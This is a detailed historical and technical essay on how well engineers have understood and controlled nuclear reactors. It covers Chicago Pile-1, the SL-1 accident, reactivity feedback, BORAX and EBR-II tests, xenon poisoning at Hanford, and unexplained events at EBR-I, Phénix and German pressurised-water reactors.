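The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) gives an account of the day based on interviews with more than a dozen of those present. A physicist pulled the last control rod out in steps. After each step the neutron count rose and levelled off, and Fermi pointed out beforehand where on the chart it would settle. Before lunch an automatic safety rod slammed in because someone had set its trip point too low. In the afternoon Fermi asked for the control rod to be pulled out one more foot and said that this time the trace would "climb and continue to climb".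 He worked out the rate of rise several times on a slide rule, found it constant, and announced that the reaction was self-sustaining.

With all the cadmium out, the intensity rose slowly. Fermi reports that it doubled about every minute, and he puts the period at about two minutes. The inhour relation with modern data gives 108 seconds for k = 1.0006. With one of the rods a centimetre from its critical position, the period was about four hours. Fermi attributes these long times to the delayed neutrons and says that they made it "rather easy" to hold the pile steady by hand. An operator only had to move a rod a centimetre or two now and then, mainly to compensate for changes in air pressure, since the nitrogen in the air absorbs neutrons. The team had also built an automatic regulator but seldom used it because manual control was so easy.

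Accounts differ on how the run ended. According to Fermi's report, the automatic safety device pulled in the rods after the power reached about half a watt. According to the version based on interviews, Fermi ordered a safety rod in at 3:53 p.m. Argonne National Laboratory gives 3:53 as the time when the reaction first became self-sustaining. The often-quoted running time of 28 minutes assumes a start at 3:25, but the official start is now 3:36, which leaves 17 minutes. The total rise in power is therefore uncertain. The 16,000-fold figure in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, assumes a 28-minute run and a doubling time of two minutes, which is twice Fermi's figure. In any case, the run had served its purpose once the rise was clearly exponential. Ten days later the team raised the power to about 200 watts and stopped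 there to keep radiation outside the building well below the accepted limit.

A participant quoted in *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (2008) recalled a reaction "that we could control in a very predictable manner". That prediction depended heavily on measurement. When Fermi compared the finished pile with the team's earlier estimates for the materials, he found that the estimates of k had probably been 0.003 or 0.004 too low, which is about half the distance between critical and prompt critical. The builders had even enclosed the pile in a balloon-cloth tent so that, if it fell short, they could remove the air and raise k by about 1%, but they never needed to. If they had built to the original plan without measuring as they went, they would have overshot the critical size by an unforeseen amount.

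They also had safeguards in case they were wrong. Any one of the cadmium strips could stop the reaction. The physicist Norman Hilberry stood by with an axe to cut the rope that held a safety rod, and three others waited above the pile with a cadmium solution. The small excess in k was probably the better protection, because even with every strip out the reactivity was less than a tenth of β. The safety rods took about two seconds to go in, which was more than fast enough for a reactor period of two minutes.

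### SL-1

SL-1 was a small boiling-water reactor at the National Reactor Testing Station in Idaho, a prototype for powering the US Army's radar stations in the Arctic. *The SL-1 Reactor*, a chapter in a history of the Idaho site, describes the evening of 3 January 1961. The reactor had been shut down for the holidays, and the day shift had disconnected the control rods from their drive mechanisms to reach the core. Three men came in to reconnect them, which required lifting each rod about three inches by hand. At 9:01 p.m., while they were working on the central rod, the reactor went prompt critical and exploded. Two men died instantly and the third within about two hours.

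The Atomic Energy Commission hired General Electric to recover the reactor and find out what had happened. General Electric's *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation* (1962) estimates that the core would have become critical with the central rod 16.7 inches out, and the rod had reached 20 inches. The extra 3.3 inches added a reactivity of about 0.024, more than three times β, so on average about an inch of travel used up the whole margin. The power rose with a period of about four milliseconds. (The formula Λ/(ρ − β), with DOE's value of Λ, gives about three milliseconds.) At that rate, power can rise from one watt to 19 gigawatts in less than a tenth of a second.

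The reactor's power peaked at about 19 gigawatts, roughly six times the heat output of a large power station's reactor. Then steam displaced the water between the fuel plates and stopped the reaction. The surge released about 130 megawatt-seconds of energy, roughly as much as burning four litres of petrol. But the steam drove the seven feet of water above the core into the lid at about 160 feet per second, and the vessel jumped about nine feet into the air.

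At first nobody could be sure that a nuclear reaction had occurred, because the reactor had been shut down and a chemical explosion seemed more likely. Chemists then found radioactive gold in the buckle of one victim's watchband and radioactive copper in a screw from a cigarette lighter. Only neutrons could have produced these, so the reactor must have gone critical. The recovery took about 475 people because radiation in the building was so intense that many could work inside for only a few minutes. General Electric's staff moved the vessel to a shielded workshop and took it apart by remote control. They found the central rod jammed in its sheath at the 20-inch position and all the others fully inserted.

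Other evidence fitted this account. The day shift had placed 44 metal wires in the core to map its neutrons, and the surviving wires showed how much energy each region had released. Melted fuel plates gave the temperatures, and explosive tests on a quarter-scale model reproduced much of the damage to the vessel. Chemical tests ruled out explosives, and a hydrogen explosion did not fit the facts either. Tests on a mock-up showed that a person could pull the rod to 20 inches even faster than the accident required. General Electric concluded that someone had lifted the rod by hand, but conceded that "positive proof is lacking".

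Nobody knows why the rod went so far beyond the three inches the job required, because all three men died and nothing in the wreckage could settle the question. The rods had been sticking slightly in the preceding weeks, so one of the men may have pulled hard on a jammed rod that suddenly came free.

General Electric found that existing knowledge could explain everything the reactor had done. The vessel was only partly full, so the water had room to gather speed, and steam at about 500 pounds per square inch produced impact pressures of 10,000. Each step was ordinary mechanics, but designers had not foreseen the combination, so their understanding of the system was incomplete. They were surprised by the violence of the explosion and not by its cause.

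Engineers already had reason to expect an accident with this cause. According to Thompson and Beckerley's book, SL-1 was the third recorded accident caused by lifting a control rod by hand, though most people believed it was the first. In June 1952, someone at Argonne National Laboratory pulled the central rod out of the ZPR-1 test assembly by hand, and four people received radiation doses. Argonne later designed SL-1. The book attributes the repetition partly to the fact that nobody had bothered to write down the lesson.

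SL-1 is therefore weak evidence that a fully understood system can still be hard to control. Once the rod had passed 17 or 18 inches, the three men could not have acted in time, whatever they knew, because a human reaction takes about fifty of the reactor's four-millisecond periods. But the designers could have acted years earlier. Physicists cannot enlarge the margin that delayed neutrons provide, but they knew its size, and a designer can limit how much of it any single action uses. In the Chicago pile, removing all the cadmium used less than a tenth of the margin. The designers of SL-1 let a single rod exceed it three times over and allowed that rod to be lifted by hand.

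## Feedback that steadies or destabilises a reactor

Delayed neutrons give operators time to respond, but the reactor's heat usually affects the reaction before the operators do. A rise in power warms the fuel and the water, which changes how many neutrons are lost without causing fission. If reactivity falls as power rises, the reactor tends to settle at a new power level, but if reactivity rises with power, a small disturbance grows.

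A feedback coefficient is the change in reactivity divided by the change in temperature, steam content or power that caused it. In a worked example, DOE uses a coefficient for water of −0.000082 per degree Fahrenheit (about −0.00015 per degree Celsius), so cooling the water by 5 °F adds 0.00041 to the reactivity. A negative temperature coefficient reduces power when the water warms, but it also means that a burst of cold water raises the power.

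### Fuel, water and steam

Uranium-238 captures neutrons very readily at certain energies, called resonances, which neutrons have to pass through as they slow down. A nucleus at rest captures only neutrons with almost exactly the resonance energy. In hot fuel the nuclei vibrate faster. A nucleus moving towards a neutron can capture it even if the neutron is slightly too slow, and one moving away can capture a neutron that is slightly too fast. This widening of the resonances is called Doppler broadening. It also makes each resonance weaker at its centre, but the fuel still absorbs nearly every neutron there, so total capture rises and reactivity falls. The effect is immediate because fission releases most of its heat in the fuel.

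Water expands as it warms, which leaves fewer hydrogen atoms between the fuel rods. Neutrons then slow down less efficiently and the fuel captures more of them at resonance energies, which lowers reactivity. But the water also absorbs fewer neutrons, which raises it. Warming lowers reactivity overall unless the core has so much water relative to its fuel that the second effect is larger. To keep this feedback negative, engineers give water-moderated power reactors less water than would maximise k. According to DOE, heat takes seconds to pass from the fuel to the water, so this feedback cannot stop a very fast rise in power.

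Steam bubbles, or voids, have the same effect as expansion but are much stronger, because steam contains far fewer atoms than the same volume of water. In the Soviet RBMK, where graphite slows the neutrons and the water mostly absorbs them, steam adds reactivity instead.

| Change | Typical effect on reactivity in a water-moderated reactor | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel 1 °C hotter | −0.00002 | At once |
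| Water 1 °C hotter | −0.00015 | After some seconds |
| Steam fills 1% more of the coolant's volume | −0.001 | Mostly after some seconds, as heat reaches the water |

The sizes for fuel and steam are rules of thumb, and all three vary with the design and the age of the fuel. Fuel has the smallest coefficient per degree, but its temperature changes by hundreds of degrees between low and full power, so its total effect can be the largest.

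### The power coefficient

The power coefficient combines these effects into the change in reactivity for each 1% rise in power. Suppose that in a pressurised-water reactor 1% more power makes the fuel 6 °C hotter and the water 0.15 °C hotter on average. With the coefficients in the table, this gives

6 × (−0.00002) + 0.15 × (−0.00015) ≈ −0.00014

Suppose an operator pulls a control rod out slightly and adds a reactivity of 0.0007. Power starts to climb and the fuel warms. When power is 1% above its old level, the feedback has removed 0.00014, and the climb slows. At 5%, the feedback has removed the whole 0.0007, k is back at 1, and power stays at the new level. The operator has to move the rod again to raise power further.

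With a positive coefficient of the same size, the same rod movement makes reactivity rise with power. When power is up 5%, reactivity has doubled to 0.0014. At 9% it is 0.002, which corresponds to a reactor period of 17 seconds, and at 24% it is 0.004, with a period of three seconds. At 41% the reactor is prompt critical. (These figures assume that temperatures keep up with power, which they would not do at the end.) An operator or an automatic system can still hold such a reactor steady by pushing a rod in early enough. The reactor is an unstable system like dx/dt = ax + u, so strength and delay limit what the controller can do.

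### When negative feedback comes too late

A negative coefficient steadies a reactor only if it acts soon enough. Without any feedback, a critical reactor stays at whatever power it has, so a rough model of a reactor with delayed negative feedback is

dx/dt = −Kx(t − T)

where x is the deviation in power, K the strength of the feedback and T its delay. This is the earlier delay equation with a = 0, and the longest tolerable delay is π/(2K). Doubling the strength of the feedback halves the delay that the system can tolerate. At the limit, power swings up and down with a period of 4T.

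Boiling-water reactors can oscillate in this way because water takes time to travel up through the core. When power rises, more steam forms and moves up the channels. The steam lowers the power. It also slows the flow, because a mixture of steam and water is harder to push through a channel than water alone. With less power, less steam forms and the flow speeds up again. Cold water enters from below, adds reactivity and raises the power. Hu, in *Stability Analysis of the Boiling Water Reactor*, calls these density-wave oscillations and says they are known to be possible wherever a coolant becomes much less dense as it passes through a heated channel. Strong pumping normally damps them.

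Engineers measure the damping by the decay ratio, the size of one swing divided by the size of the one before. At a ratio of 0.6, a 10% swing shrinks to less than 1% in five cycles. At a ratio of 1, the swings continue indefinitely, and above 1 they grow.

On 9 March 1988, Unit 2 of the LaSalle plant in Illinois was running at 84% power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 88-39* (1988) describes how a technician testing a water-level instrument opened the wrong valve. The false readings caused both recirculation pumps, which drive water through the core, to shut down. Only natural circulation remained, and power fell to about 40%. The plant's control system then began cutting off the heaters that warm the returning water, and the colder water added reactivity.

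About five minutes after the pumps stopped, the operators saw the power reading swing between 25% and 50% every two or three seconds. They recognised that the core was unstable and tried to restart a pump but failed. At about seven minutes, while they were preparing to scram the reactor by hand, it scrammed automatically at 118% of full power.

The control-room recorders responded too slowly to show operators the full size of the swings. A high-speed recorder showed swings of up to about 75% of full power from trough to peak, and the commission's staff estimated that they had reached at least 100% by the time of the scram. The fuel stayed within its limits.

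The operators may have been lucky that the pump did not start. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *AEOD Concerns Regarding the Power Oscillation Event at LaSalle 2 (BWR-5)* (1988) points out that a restart would have sent cold water into an unstable core and added reactivity quickly. In a computer simulation for the same investigation, the reactivity just before the scram was about half of β. Each power swing took about 2.5 seconds, but the fuel needs five to seven seconds to pass on its heat, so the investigators concluded that gamma rays from the fuel were probably heating the water directly.

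Nobody at the plant expected this, because the licensing calculation had given a decay ratio of 0.60 and the regulator accepted anything below 0.8 as evidence of stability. When General Electric, the reactor's designer, repeated the analysis with data from the event, the result depended heavily on the assumed distribution of power in the core. In 1984 the company had advised plants to insert control rods immediately if the recirculation pumps stopped. LaSalle's owner had left this advice out of its procedures because the calculated margin was so large, and had not trained its operators for such an event. Yet a foreign reactor had already reported swings of 75% of its average power in June 1982. In a test at the same reactor in October 1983, power in different parts of the core rose and fell out of step, which can partly hide an oscillation from instruments that show average power.

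At LaSalle, therefore, engineers failed to understand the system as a whole. They knew each step in the loop but miscalculated how the steps would combine, and their confidence in the calculation led them to omit a simple rule that operators insert rods whenever the pumps stopped. That rule would probably have prevented the swings, and it did not depend on an accurate decay ratio.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Bulletin No. 88-07* (1988) then asked all owners of boiling-water reactors to make sure they had adequate procedures, instruments and training. An apparently similar oscillation still occurred at a plant in Washington State in August 1992, and the commission's *Inspection Report 50-397/92-30* (1992) investigates it. A research progress report, *Analysis of nuclear reactor instability phenomena*, judged that theorists understood fairly well when such oscillations begin but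 not how oscillations of large amplitude develop.

### Tests of steam feedback: BORAX

According to Lynceans' *Remembering the Importance of the Boiling Reactor Experiments (BORAX)*, the common view before 1952 was that boiling inside a core would make a reactor destructively unstable. Samuel Untermyer proposed that steam would steady the reaction, and Argonne National Laboratory built a small reactor, BORAX-I, in the Idaho desert to test the idea. It was ready in May 1953 and had aluminium-clad fuel plates in a tank of water, shielded by a bank of earth ten feet thick.

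The experimenters added reactivity suddenly, in increasingly severe tests. In more than two hundred experiments, the chain reaction stopped each time before the aluminium reached its melting point of about 660 °C. The team then got permission to destroy the reactor in a final test. Walter Zinn, Argonne's director, justified it to the Atomic Energy Commission by writing that, at worst, the site would be out of use for some weeks during decontamination. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) explains that nuclear hazards would remain a matter of speculation until scientists measured the effects of accidents.

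On 22 July 1954 the team forcefully removed a control rod. The reactor exploded with the force of three or four sticks of dynamite, by Idaho National Laboratory's account, and threw debris and black smoke more than a hundred feet into the air. An official table, *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970*, records 4.68 × 10¹⁸ fissions. That is about 150 megawatt-seconds of energy, slightly more than in the SL-1 accident seven years later. The team had wanted to destroy the reactor, but the table still lists the test as an accident, with the cause "Estimate of expected excursion too low", meaning that the power surge was larger than they had predicted.

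The BORAX tests supported Untermyer and helped make boiling-water reactors possible. They also showed that steam feedback protects a reactor only from disturbances below a certain size. In a larger one, the fuel releases a destructive amount of energy before enough steam can form.

### Tests without a scram: EBR-II

Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), also in Idaho, produced 62.5 megawatts of heat and about 20 of electricity. It was a fast reactor, meaning it had no moderator and ran on neutrons that had not slowed down much. The core, the main pumps and a heat exchanger sat in a large pool of liquid sodium coolant.

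On 3 April 1986, operators at EBR-II ran two tests of passive safety, which relies on physics such as thermal expansion or natural circulation rather than operator action or powered equipment. Both tests began at full power. *Demonstration of passive safety features in EBR-II* mentions about 60 visitors, including 13 foreign specialists.

In the first test, operators switched off the coolant pumps, as if the plant had lost its outside electricity, and bypassed the emergency shutdowns that low flow would have triggered. The pumps took about 95 seconds to run down, while a small auxiliary pump continued on a battery. The sodium flowed more slowly and grew hotter, which made the core and its supports expand. The expansion let more neutrons escape, so the power fell towards zero.

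Planchon, Golden and colleagues (1987), in *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests*, predicted that the metal tubes around the hottest fuel would reach at most 802 °C, allowing for uncertainty. This was above the usual limit of 715 °C for such events, so before the tests they heated fuel samples in a furnace and ran one fuel assembly hot in the reactor until it leaked. In the tests, the coolant temperatures they measured near the top of the core agreed well with their predictions, and the reactor suffered no damage.

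In the second test, operators stopped the sodium loop that carried heat from the pool to the steam generators. The ordinary scrams stayed active, but conditions never reached the levels needed to trigger them. The sodium entering the core warmed, the structures around the core expanded, and the reaction died away.

A short calculation shows how much warming this required. Going from zero to full power lowered EBR-II's reactivity by 0.30 of β, so bringing the power back to zero gave that amount back. To cancel it, the incoming sodium had to become hotter, and each extra degree Celsius removed about 0.0072 of β:

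0.30 / 0.0072 ≈ 42 °C

The sodium leaving the core became cooler than it had been at full power, because the core was no longer adding much heat to it.

EBR-II's metal fuel was important to this result because it conducts heat well and so runs only a little hotter than the sodium. Most large reactors use uranium oxide, which conducts heat poorly and becomes much hotter inside. When power falls, oxide fuel cools a lot, which reduces Doppler broadening and adds reactivity. The coolant has to become much hotter to compensate. A strong Doppler effect, which is valuable against a sudden surge, can therefore make it harder for a reactor to shut down passively when it loses cooling.

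The team took other precautions besides relying on passive safety. They worked up to the full-power test through loss-of-flow tests that began at about 17% power, and compared measurements with predictions after each one. In the final test they kept a special scram ready in case the temperature rose too far. They also disconnected the control-rod motors, because pulling out a rod could easily have outweighed the feedback. If the pumps had stopped abruptly at high power, the reactor would have needed a scram. A slower rundown makes the test much milder, and the predicted peak was only 604 °C for pumps that took 600 seconds to stop.

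### Tests on gas-cooled reactors

China's HTR-PM, a power plant in Shandong province, has two reactors that use graphite as the moderator and helium as the coolant. The fuel is in graphite balls 6 cm across, each containing thousands of ceramic-coated uranium particles. In August and September 2023, engineers tested each reactor at 200 megawatts of heat by cutting power to the helium blowers and the pumps that supply water to the steam generators. Duckett reports in *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test* that temperatures rose to around 900 °C, well below the fuel's limit of 1,620 °C, then dropped and levelled off. The engineers monitored the reactors for 50 hours.

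These tests demonstrated less than the EBR-II tests in one respect. *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, an analysis by the German nuclear safety organisation GRS, notes that switching off the equipment triggered a scram. Control rods therefore helped to end the chain reaction, and the tests mainly showed that the core could lose its decay heat (the heat that radioactive fission products give off after shutdown) without powered cooling.

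A smaller Japanese reactor, the 30-megawatt HTTR, has passed the harder test. JAEA's *Experiment to Demonstrate That HTGR Stabilizes the Safety State* (2025) reports that operators stopped all the helium circulators at full power and prevented the control rods from being inserted. Power fell to almost nothing within 15 minutes. After about 14 hours the chain reaction restarted, because the core had cooled and some of the xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, had decayed. Power then settled at about 1.2%, with the fuel at roughly 800 °C. The feedback held the power low enough for the heat to escape safely, although it did not prevent the chain reaction from restarting.

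### What passive safety costs

Engineers designed all these reactors to need little control, using what they understood before the reactors ran. A designer who understands feedback can choose the fuel, the amount of moderator, the size of the core or the run-down time of the pumps to make a reactor behave more like a house with a thermostat. Operators then have hours to act on a disturbance that would otherwise require a quick and correct response.

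The HTR-PM's passive safety depends on a low power density, about 3.2 megawatts per cubic metre of core, which is roughly a thirtieth that of a pressurised-water reactor. Dong (2025), in *Featured article on Nature Communications*, writes that designers of such reactors usually limit each one to around 200 megawatts of heat to keep it passively safe. A core produces heat in proportion to its volume but loses it through its surface, so a larger core of the same shape would get hotter. The Chinese engineers instead connect several small reactors to one turbine. They estimate that electricity from the HTR-PM costs about 20% more than electricity from commercial pressurised-water plants, according to Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone*, and expect mass production to reduce the cost.

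Protection against one kind of accident also does not guarantee protection against others. In the HTR-PM, the steam generator operates at a higher pressure than the reactor, so a leak could let water into the core. GRS warns that the water would add reactivity and corrode the graphite, and that air could do serious damage if it entered through two leaks at once. The designers placed the steam generator lower than the core and included ways to isolate it. For such reasons, the IAEA advised in the early 1990s against calling a whole reactor "inherently safe" without saying which accidents the term covers.

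The tests are still good evidence that a reactor does not have to be hard to control in the accidents they covered. But most commercial reactors are large water-cooled plants with oxide fuel. Their negative coefficients steady the chain reaction, but many of these plants need powered equipment to cool the fuel after a shutdown.

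## Xenon and other effects that early models missed

Fuel temperature and steam change a reactor's reactivity within seconds. Xenon-135, a radioactive gas that builds up in the fuel, changes it over hours. The builders of the first large reactor learned how strong this effect was only when it stopped their chain reaction, so they had not fully understood their reactor. Later reactors also surprised competent engineers, and some of those surprises still lack an agreed explanation.

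### How xenon-135 builds up

A xenon-135 nucleus is several thousand times as likely to absorb a slow neutron as a uranium-235 nucleus is. Only about 0.3% of fissions produce xenon-135 directly. By DOE's figures, another 6% produce tellurium-135, which soon decays into iodine-135. The iodine hardly absorbs neutrons, but it decays into xenon-135 with a half-life of about 6.6 hours. The xenon then either decays, with a half-life of about 9.2 hours according to nuceng.ca's *xenon effects* (2005), or absorbs a neutron and becomes xenon-136, which has little effect on the reaction.

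Two equations describe this:

dI/dt = γ₁F − λ₁I

dX/dt = γ₂F + λ₁I − λ₂X − σφX

I and X are the amounts of iodine-135 and xenon-135, and F is the fission rate. The yields γ₁ and γ₂ are 0.06 and 0.003, and the decay rates λ₁ and λ₂ are 0.105 and 0.076 per hour. The last term is the rate at which neutrons burn away xenon, where φ is the neutron flux, the number of neutrons crossing a square centimetre each second, and σ measures how readily xenon absorbs them.

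At a flux of 5 × 10¹³, σφ is about 0.47 per hour, six times the decay rate, so neutrons remove 86% of the xenon and decay removes the rest. The core then holds about five times as much iodine as xenon. A scram makes F and φ almost zero. Neutrons stop burning xenon, but the stored iodine goes on producing it, at first about seven times as fast as it decays. Solving the equations gives these amounts:

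| Hours after shutdown | Xenon, relative to the amount at full power |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 2.5 |
| 24 | 1.6 |
| 36 | 0.8 |
| 72 | 0.07 |

The xenon peak is higher and comes later if the flux was higher before the shutdown. DOE puts the peak at 10 to 11 hours after shutdown. If the flux was below about 5 × 10¹², there is no peak, because most of the xenon was already decaying rather than absorbing neutrons.

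At full power in this example, xenon absorbs about 0.054 of the 2.42 neutrons that each fission releases. These are slow neutrons that have already escaped most other losses, so losing them lowers k by more than their share of the total. The reduction is roughly 0.03, or four or five times β, the delayed-neutron fraction, and it rises to about 0.08 at the xenon peak. If operators cannot add that much reactivity by withdrawing control rods or diluting the boron in the water, they have to wait for the xenon to decay, a period engineers call xenon dead time. DOE explains that power reactors normally run at a flux below about 5 × 10¹³ so that they can restart promptly.

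### A hidden variable with a lag

No gauge in the control room directly measures how much xenon is in the core. Engineers calculate the amount from the reactor's power over the past two or three days, using the equations above. They can also infer it from how far out the control rods must be to keep k at 1, if they know every other effect on reactivity. Someone who didn't know about xenon would see only that the rods had to keep moving to hold k at 1.

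Xenon also moves in the wrong direction at first when power changes. If operators double the power, neutrons immediately burn xenon faster, but the iodine is still at its old level. Xenon falls for about five hours, which adds reactivity, and then climbs for a day or two to a higher level than before. If they halve the power, xenon rises for seven or eight hours before it starts to fall. A reactor at half power may therefore be gaining xenon if operators cut it from full power six hours ago, but losing xenon if they did so twelve hours ago. Operators can't tell from the present readings alone which way to move the rods next. The operators at Chernobyl had to deal with xenon on the night of the accident.

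In a large core, xenon can make the power swing from one side to the other. Suppose a misaligned control rod leaves the left half of the core with slightly more power than the right. On the left, neutrons burn xenon faster, so power rises further. On the right, xenon accumulates and power falls. Meanwhile, the left half is producing more iodine. Hours later this iodine decays into xenon, which lowers power on the left, while the right half, which has made less iodine, recovers. The cycle takes about 15 hours.

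Such an oscillation can change the local power by a factor of three or more while the total power hardly changes. It occurs only in cores so large that neutrons from one side have little effect on the other. Strongly negative temperature coefficients damp it, which is one of DOE's reasons for designing reactors to have them. With several detectors in the core, 15 hours is also ample time to respond.

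### Hanford's B Reactor

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, needed large reactors to make plutonium. The chemical company DuPont built the first, the B Reactor, at Hanford in Washington State. Construction began in October 1943 and finished within 11 months (Davis, 2014, *Seven Decades Past, A New Dawn*). The reactor's design power was 250 megawatts, nearly a hundred times that of the most powerful earlier reactor (*Piles of piles*, 2020).

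This jump in power helps explain why nobody had seen the effect before. At a hundredth of the flux in the example above, only about 6% of the xenon would absorb a neutron, and the rest would decay first. Weaker reactors would therefore have shown little sign of the effect.

*Calculation of xenon in a Hanford pile*, a technical report on the reactors, records that the designers expected some fission products to absorb neutrons strongly and provided spare reactivity, although they did not know which isotopes these would be. The physicist John Wheeler had warned that such products could "poison" the reaction, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*.

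Fermi put in the first piece of uranium on 13 September 1944, and loading took two weeks. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, the reactor ran without incident from just after midnight until about 3 a.m. on 27 September, at a higher power than any earlier chain reaction. Then the reactivity began to fall. Operators kept withdrawing the control rods to hold the power, until the rods were fully out and the reaction stopped. Some hours later, the reactor could start again.

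Crawford Greenewalt of DuPont plotted the readings that night, found a straight line and concluded that something radioactive must be decaying. (Greenewalt remembered using paper with two logarithmic scales, but radioactive decay gives a straight line on paper with only one, so that detail is probably wrong.) The others had solved the problem by the next day. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room*, Wheeler proposed that radioactive iodine was turning into a xenon isotope that absorbed neutrons. Fermi confirmed this by calculation and found that extra reactivity would overcome the effect.

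The data the designers lacked may already have existed. According to *Scientific Spirit of Chien-Shiung Wu* (2025), the physicist Emilio Segrè disclosed that he and Wu had obtained data on xenon's absorption of neutrons before the war. But the same source describes the pre-war work as a study of xenon's radioactivity, so that work may have supplied half-lives rather than absorption data.

The extra reactivity came from extra fuel, as DuPont had enlarged the original design from 1,500 fuel channels to 2,004. A DuPont participant quoted by the Nuclear Museum recalled going with a colleague, George Graves, to tell the manufacturing director that the reactor would probably fall short of 250 megawatts. They proposed adding more channels and putting more uranium in each one. The change had to be quick because the shield blocks, through which workers would insert the fuel, were about to leave for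 Hanford. Some scientists complained that DuPont was being too cautious.

Accounts differ on how much the engineers foresaw. The Los Alamos Daily Post credits Graves with leaving room for such an emergency, whereas *The Manhattan Project* calls the extra channels fortuitous. The DuPont participant's account falls in between, describing a general doubt about the design power but no particular suspicion of xenon. Bankoff (2004), himself a participant, complained in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* that well-known histories had played down the role of DuPont's engineers.

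The reactor produced its first irradiated uranium by Christmas Day but did not reach full design power until February 1945. Two sister reactors started with full fuel loads, one in December and the other in February. The physicists had correctly identified xenon as the cause in about a day, but they still needed the extra 504 channels to overcome its effect and reach design power.

### EBR-I

EBR-I, the predecessor of EBR-II at the Idaho site, had a core about the size of a football. In December 1951 it became the first reactor to generate electricity. Well before the accident, its operators had noticed odd behavior when cooling was unusually weak for the power. Whitham, Jacobson and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory report that the reactor had shown a "prompt-positive" power coefficient in these runs, meaning that reactivity rose at once as power rose.

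On 29 November 1955 they investigated it. With the coolant flow stopped, they withdrew control rods until power was growing with a period of about 60 seconds, and let it climb. According to Idaho National Laboratory, they planned to scram the reactor at 1,500 kilowatts or when the fission rate was doubling every second. At that moment an assistant misunderstood the operator's instruction and inserted a slow-moving control rod instead of the fast one. The operator pressed the right button, but too late. The core passed 1,100 °C and nearly half of the fuel melted, according to EBSCO's *Meltdown Occurs in the First Breeder Reactor*, which mentions no reports of radiation exposure.

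The usual explanation is that the fuel rods bent. A rod near the edge of a core is hotter on the side that faces the middle. That side expands more, and the rod bows inwards if it is held at both ends. This packs the fuel more tightly, so fewer neutrons leak out and reactivity rises. Touran (2022) describes a competing effect in the plate that held the tops of the rods. As the plate warmed from below, it bent into a shallow cup and spread the rods apart, which lowered reactivity. But the fuel heated before the plate did, so when power rose quickly, the inward bowing came first. In 1957 Argonne installed a new core with spacers that held the fuel rigid, and comparing the two cores helped identify the cause.

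Engineers in 1955 knew that hot metal expands and that a more compact core leaks fewer neutrons. They had even measured the positive coefficient. But they had not worked out how the heat, the rods and the plate would act together, or in what order. The explanation took a few years, and part of it is still unsettled. Lellouche (1975), in *The EBR-I Incident*, found that calculations fitted the record of the accident far better if heating of the coolant had also added reactivity in the later stages. Bowing could still have caused the early rise, but this finding suggests that it does not explain the whole accident.

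### Phénix

Phénix was a French fast reactor, also cooled by sodium, that produced 250 megawatts of electricity. It first went critical in 1973. Its neutron readings suddenly plunged four times in 1989 and 1990, and each time the protection system shut the reactor down. The French name for these events translates as "emergency shutdowns by negative reactivity".

A drop in power is harmless in itself, but it was worrying that nobody knew the cause. If the fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods) had moved apart, they might in other circumstances move closer together and raise the power.

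French researchers investigated the events through the 1990s, including with special tests at very low power, but did not find a satisfactory explanation. They tried again when Phénix was about to close. In 2009 they used a purpose-built device in the core to push the assemblies outwards like the petals of a flower. Gros, Dupraz and colleagues (2011) report that this lowered the reactivity, as expected. *New investigations of the Phenix negative reactivity events* (2012) adds that in simulations an outward movement could produce a signal like those of 1989 and 1990. Tests also confirmed that one experimental assembly behaved abnormally when it heated up, and the researchers based a new scenario on this behaviour.

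After more than twenty years, they had a plausible mechanism and a suspected trigger but no proof, because a simulation that matches a signal does not rule out other causes. In a document on the closing tests, ASN, the French nuclear safety regulator, described the analysis of the events as not yet fully consolidated.

### Neutron noise in pressurised-water reactors

Neutron readings flicker slightly even when a reactor runs at steady power. Engineers call this neutron noise and have long used it to detect unseen loose or vibrating parts. Between about 2000 and 2009, the noise grew two- to threefold within a few years in reactors built by the German company KWU in Germany, Switzerland and Spain. *Strukturmechanische Forschungen zur Entstehung von Brennelementverformungen in DWR* (Bläsius, Arndt and colleagues, 2020) describes a swing that repeats roughly once a second, in which readings rise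 in one half of the core as they fall in the other, so total power hardly changes.

The swings in neutron flux were large enough to interfere with operation. Readings from detectors outside one German core varied by up to 10% around their average. Bläsius, Herb and Küntzel (2016) report in *Untersuchung der Ursachen für Neutronenflussschwankungen* that some plants had to reduce power and that at least one reactor scrammed. Engineers also had to filter the signal, partly so that staff would not get used to the power-limiting system responding unnecessarily.

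The noise rose around the time plants introduced a new type of fuel assembly. Its grids hold the fuel rods by the springiness of their own sheet metal, which relaxes under irradiation, often within the first operating cycle. The rods then no longer stiffen the assembly, so it bends more easily. The noise fell again when plants switched to stiffer assemblies.

This points to vibration, but the details remain unexplained. The fluctuations in water temperature that engineers used to blame would have to be unrealistically large, about 10 °C, to produce a 10% swing. A disturbance that travelled round the cooling circuit and returned stronger would take about ten seconds per lap, far too long for a one-second rhythm. The reactor vessel and the steel barrel around the core are too stiff to sway so slowly, and nobody had changed them. One clue is that water takes about 1.1 seconds to pass through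 the core, close to the period of the swing.

The leading hypothesis is that most of the assemblies sway together in the flowing water. Viebach, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *Neutron Noise Patterns from Coupled Fuel-Assembly Vibrations*, simulated this and reproduced the measured pattern at about the right size. But they chose the forces between assemblies to make them move in step, and did not explain why real assemblies would do so. Bläsius, Herb and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanical model for the motion of RPV internals affecting neutron flux noise*, also reproduced the pattern, but the swings were too small to account for the measurements. In their model, a disturbance in one place did not spread across the core, so a core-wide oscillation of the water would have to drive the assemblies together.

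Dumonteil (2024), in *Rough neutron fields and nuclear reactor noise*, still calls such events "only partially understood" and proposes a different explanation. Engineers usually treat noise with linear theory, in which doubling the disturbance doubles the response. Dumonteil argues that above a certain noise level, the neutrons may enter a regime where this theory fails and the power becomes uneven across the core. The proposal is a mathematical analogy with the growth of rough surfaces, supported so far by a comparison with two past events.

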